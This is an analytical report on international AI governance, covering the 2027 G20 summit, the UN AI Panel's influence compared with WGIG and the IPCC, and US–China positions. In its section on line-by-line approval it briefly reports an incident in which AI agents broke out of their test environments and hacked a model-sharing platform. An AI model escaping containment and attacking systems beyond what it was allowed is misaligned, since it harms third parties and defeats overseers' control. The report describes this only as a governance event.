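- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The country holding the presidency normally drafts the G20's texts, and the members' officials negotiate them by consensus. Business and civil society groups usually send recommendations but don't take part in the negotiations.

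Britain could cite the Panel in support of the third guardrail, because the Panel warned that governments mostly see the test data developers choose to share. But the wording is more likely to come from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Britain will first have to get agreement on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. That is a sensible place to start, since a government that rejects international rules may still accept a common way of testing models.

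Agreement will still be difficult. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reports that President Trump rejects the global rules Britain is seeking. In September 2026 every G20 member, including China and Russia, backed an American text favouring light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). American negotiators in Manchester can quote that text as one that all G20 members have already accepted.

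France chose a smaller group. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. France or Canada, which both signed, could still propose the Paris Call's wording on incident alerts in the Compact review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, and would find it awkward to lobby against their own promise.

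In September 2026 the US government announced a direct dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting President Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The Panel can't contribute on that subject because its mandate excludes military uses. It could be more useful on incidents, where the two governments will need to decide which are serious enough to report.

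### Four conditions that helped WGIG

WGIG, the working group whose wording governments copied into the Tunis Agenda, had four advantages that the AI Panel shares only in part.

| Condition | WGIG in 2005 | AI Panel in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate to propose | "Proposals for action, as appropriate" | Reports must be "non-prescriptive" |
| Finished wording | A definition and a list of functions for a forum | Findings, without draft clauses |
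| A negotiation waiting for the result | Tunis summit, five months after the report | Compact review, but only indirectly, through the Dialogue |
| A deadlock that makes an outside proposal useful | Both blocs needed a deal before the summit | The United States opposes UN governance of AI |

The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, have interpreted their mandate strictly. According to Brookings, they declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. This may limit their influence less than it seems, because defining a term is not policy advice, and the sentence that governments copied most faithfully from WGIG was a definition. If the Panel published a clear definition of a "serious AI incident", a co-facilitator could put it in a draft.

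The Panel and Dialogue are less closely linked to a negotiation than WGIG was. The Panel reports to the Dialogue, and the co-facilitators of the Compact review are not obliged to use the Panel's findings. They could start without them, as the drafting group at the 1999 tourism talks started without the conclusions of the tourism dialogue.

Deadlock is the hardest condition to reproduce. In 2005 the United States could accept a discussion forum and still keep its authority over the internet's root zone file. Governments have already created such a forum for AI, so nobody can offer it as a new concession. Governments could still offer to renew it, because so far they have authorised only one more Dialogue. If they can't agree on anything firmer in 2027, they may well settle for more meetings. That would resemble the creation of the Internet Governance Forum, but governments could do it without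 drawing on the Panel's report.

### What the climate panel gave the 1992 convention

The General Assembly asked for possible elements of a climate convention in 1988 and supported preparations for negotiating one in 1989. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, finished its first assessment in August 1990. That December the Assembly set up a committee to negotiate the convention, and governments adopted the text in May 1992. The assessment strengthened the case for talks that governments already expected to hold, so it was less decisive than its timing suggests.

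The IPCC was also free to propose what a treaty should contain, which the AI Panel is not. Its working group on policy responses, which included many government officials, listed elements for a climate convention. The group suggested following the 1985 ozone convention, in which governments had agreed on general obligations and left the details to later protocols. Governments gave the climate convention a similar structure, but diplomats knew the ozone agreement well and might have copied it anyway.

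The IPCC's numbers had less effect on what governments promised. The first assessment found that stabilising carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases at their existing concentrations would require immediate emission cuts of more than 60%. In the convention, governments made stabilising concentrations their objective but set no level or date. Developed countries accepted only a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, because the United States would not agree to a binding target.

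The IPCC therefore probably influenced how governments described the problem more than what they agreed to do about it. A comparable result for the AI Panel would be a Compact review in which governments recognised that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous systems, but did not require any company to delay releasing one.

### Line-by-line approval and the dispute over "welcome"

Governments have a say in the IPCC's reports that they do not have in the AI Panel's. The IPCC's authors write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, in a closed session that lasts several days. The authors attend to make sure changes stay consistent with the long report, which governments accept as a whole.

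This procedure can change the content. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe human influence on the climate before settling on the word "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures showing emissions grouped by countries' income, because some governments feared that others would use the figures against them in climate negotiations.

Without this step, the AI Panel can publish uncomfortable findings, such as the American and Chinese shares of computing power, without either government's consent. It can also work quickly. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel described the incident in a brief released as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*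 (2026).

Governments do not approve the AI Panel's report, so they are not committed to its findings. The United States, for example, also voted against appointing the Panel's members, so it can reject any finding without contradicting itself.

However, approving a summary does not bind governments very tightly. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, governments invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and in October 2018 they approved the report's summary. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most of them wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, although American and Saudi delegates had taken part in the approval session. The paragraph needed consensus, and the talks on it failed. In the final decision, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited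 countries to use the information in it.

The AI Panel could face the same dispute in the Compact review. According to IISD, governments welcomed the Panel's establishment in the WSIS+20 outcome, before it had published any findings. Welcoming its later findings would be a larger step, and the United States would have good reason to resist.

### Whether governments will settle AI rules elsewhere

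People who expect the UN bodies to make agreement easier point to shared evidence and repeated contact. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July saw growing agreement across international forums on which AI risks matter, and partly credited the Panel and the International AI Safety Report. More than one thought the Geneva meeting had given governments in the global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. The discussion was anonymous, so readers can't tell how many held this view or whom they worked for.

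Schoemaker points out that arrangements outside the UN choose their own members and give no standing to anyone else. Schoemaker also suggests that governments could review each other's digital policies, as they review human rights records in the UN's Universal Periodic Review. Such reviews, Schoemaker argues, have changed behaviour without being binding. The Panel's findings could give reviewers a common starting point, if governments agreed to be reviewed.

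Sceptics can point to what the leading states and companies are doing. In the Security Council in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in July to establish, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Brookings notes that company leaders proposed their own standards process at the G7 summit in June. In September, several executives signed an agreement with Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

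The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* explains why this pattern may last. A country that hosts most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries that host none. Countries that neither build models nor regulate them effectively would gain the most from international standards but have the least power to insist on them. Even a majority in the General Assembly can't compel an American or Chinese company to open its models to inspection.

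The disagreement depends on whether the United States and China need anything from the other 191 member states. The two countries can run an incident channel or agree on limits for their own companies by themselves. But they would need other states to cooperate if they wanted to learn about incidents elsewhere or stop developers from moving to places with weaker rules. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on limits for the most advanced models, at least for 2027. The UN has a better chance of contributing to common definitions, incident reporting and help for poorer countries.

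Governments can also carry wording from one of these negotiations to another. If they agree on a definition in New York in September 2027, Britain could use it in Manchester two months later, by which time every G20 country would already have accepted it. Wording first agreed in Manchester would come too late for the Compact review. The next chance to add it to a UN text would be the 2028 review of the Pact for the Future, the wider UN agreement to which governments attached the Compact. IISD reports that Philémon Yang, as President of the General Assembly, wanted governments to link the two reviews.
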